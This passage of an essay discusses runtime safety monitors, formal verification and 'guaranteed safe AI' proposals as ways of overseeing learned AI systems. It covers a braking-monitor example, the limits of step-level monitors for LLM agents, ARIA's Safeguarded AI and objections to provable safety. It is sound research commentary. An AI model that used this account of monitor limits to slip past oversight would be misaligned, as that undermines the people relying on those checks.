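and otherwise it brakes. The invariant is v²/(2b) ≤ d, which means that the car can still stop in time. It has to hold at the start. If the monitor leaves the network in charge, the test guarantees that the invariant still holds at the next check. If the monitor brakes, the stopping distance shrinks by exactly the distance the car covers. The proof never mentions how the network works.

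With v = 10, b = 5, a = 2 and T = 0.1, the monitor brakes unless the obstacle is at least 11.4 metres away. A perfect driver could wait until 10 metres, so the monitor may brake up to 1.4 metres earlier than necessary. If the monitor ran only twice a second, it would need 17.35 metres. Users have to trust the monitor, its clock, the brakes on that road surface, and the measurements of v and d.

Monitors are harder to use when a task has many steps. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies about formal checks on AI agents, describes runtime monitoring as the most mature approach and the only one with demonstrated use in production, but its guarantees cover only one step or a short period. In an experiment the survey highlights, agents carried out transactions with software tools, and stopping most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion of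 the task. For example, if an agent cancels a customer's old booking and a monitor then stops it from making the new one, the customer is left without a booking.

The remaining option is to remove the network. The learned optimiser by Singh and colleagues produced slower programs on average than Wyvern, the hand-written optimiser it imitated. Going back to Wyvern would therefore simplify the system and produce faster code on average, although 9.8% of programs ran faster with the learned version. Users would then have to trust Wyvern, or keep checking its output with Alive2 and trust Alive2 instead. Results like this are a good reason to compare a network with the best conventional method before working on proofs about it.

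### Proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI

Some researchers want to apply the same division of labour to very capable AI systems. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose that people should never have to trust a powerful AI, only the proofs it supplies. Computers would run a program only with a proof that it meets a stated requirement. Researchers would extract anything useful a network has learned into ordinary code that a machine can verify, much as the decision tree replaced the network that played Pong.

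David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a broader plan with three components in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification, possibly only with a stated probability. The AI system itself can be opaque. The guarantee depends on the world model and the specification, and no proof checker can compare these with reality.

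A world model for a hospital or a power grid would be far too large for people to write unaided, so at least part of it would probably have to be learned, which would bring a learned component back into the trusted base. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that accurate predictions don't show that a world model is safe, because errors in its observations, memory or dynamics can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that people can also analyse formally. As it learned, an agent would build a simplified symbolic version of its model and measure how far the two differ. This is a research agenda with some early results on measuring the difference, not a working system.

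The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has been putting some of these ideas into practice through Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple launched. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan in early 2024 was to show that frontier AI can bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields. One part would have paid a dedicated team to develop the machine learning that the programme needed. ARIA cancelled that part in November 2025 because staff thought they would probably not select any of the applicants and expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon (ARIA, 2025).

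The money and effort went to the mathematical tools instead. This fits the argument for concentrating on the trusted side, since proposers improved quickly without ARIA's help. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* named cybersecurity and microelectronics as likely first applications. ARIA has since narrowed the focus to cybersecurity, and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser. World models are comparatively easy to write for computers, because people designed them and can describe them precisely, so the narrower focus leaves open whether the approach would work for a hospital.

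### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson makes the best-known case against these proposals in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a proof is about symbols, while the dangers that worry people most involve systems that nobody can model or measure well enough. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, someone would need an accurate model of the human body and of everything the sequence might do in it. Perception and intent are also hard to formalize, since there is no complete formal definition of a pedestrian or of a request made with bad intentions. Kang and Kim argue from logic that a checker can settle whether a proof is correct, but not whether a probability learned from data is, because that depends on the world and not on a mathematical definition. In practice, according to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, tools that translate English requirements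 into formal ones usually get the grammar right but often get the meaning wrong.

This objection succeeds against any promise to prove that an AI system will do no harm, but it has less force against a narrower aim. A laboratory can't prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, but it may be able to prove that its synthesis machine makes only sequences that an authorised biologist has signed. A person then judges harm, and the proof ensures that nobody bypasses that judgement. Likewise, the car's monitor needs only the distance to the nearest solid object, which radar can measure, so it doesn't have to recognise a pedestrian.

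However, radar may not be enough, because a plastic bag and a child can be at the same distance, and a car that brakes for every bag will cause accidents. If a camera network classifies the road as clear when a child is eight metres ahead, the monitor will leave the network in control, and the monitor's proof will not help. In such cases the network has to stay in the trusted base. Engineers can still limit what they rely on it for, combine it with other sensors and measure its error rate on the road.

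A different objection is that conventional code fails too. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) renew the criticism of machine-checked proof that they began with Perlis in 1979. They point out that a proof checker is software written by fallible people and depends on a compiler and an operating system that are no more certain. They regard the soundness bugs of 2026 as evidence that checking merely hides the need for trust. They also worry that if a false lemma gets into a widely used library, people could derive false results from it for years without anyone noticing.

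They include the language model that found the proof among the things a reader must trust, but a sound checker makes that model irrelevant. They also blame nanoda's failure on the Collatz proof on blind spots it shared with Lean's kernel, whereas the proof used two unrelated bugs. But they are right that a small checker can be wrong and that millions of theorems may depend on it. Even so, the argument for shrinking requires only that such a checker be easier to correct than a network. After Lean's developers repair the kernel, anyone can run the stored proofs through it again and find out which ones relied on the bug. If a network had approved the theorems, a retrained network might give different verdicts on some of them, and nobody would know which network was right.

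Learned tools have also become some of the best auditors. AI models helped find most of the soundness bugs for which Lean's release notes name a discoverer. Banning learned tools altogether could therefore make a system less safe, but they can audit it from outside the trusted base. When a model reports a bug, a person can confirm it with a test. If a model finds no bugs, that adds some confidence, but it shouldn't be the only reason for calling a program safe. A team with a small budget may reasonably pay for a month of AI bug-hunting before it pays for any proof.

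Verification also takes a lot of work. The original proof for seL4, published in 2009, took about 20 person-years for roughly 8,700 lines of C. The proof for xv6, a program about three-quarters as long, took 102 days with the help of AI agents. The theorems differ, so the comparison is rough, but learned provers have clearly reduced the effort. The effort is still substantial, since the xv6 proof has about 240 lines for each line of the program, and changes to the program can break it.

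A monitor or a certificate checker can be much smaller than the network it guards, so shrinking the learned part of the trusted stack doesn't require verifying everything that a phone or a car runs, which no team will do soon. The remaining work is deciding what the monitor should allow. AI provers have done little to reduce that work, because it consists of writing the specification, which people still have to audit.
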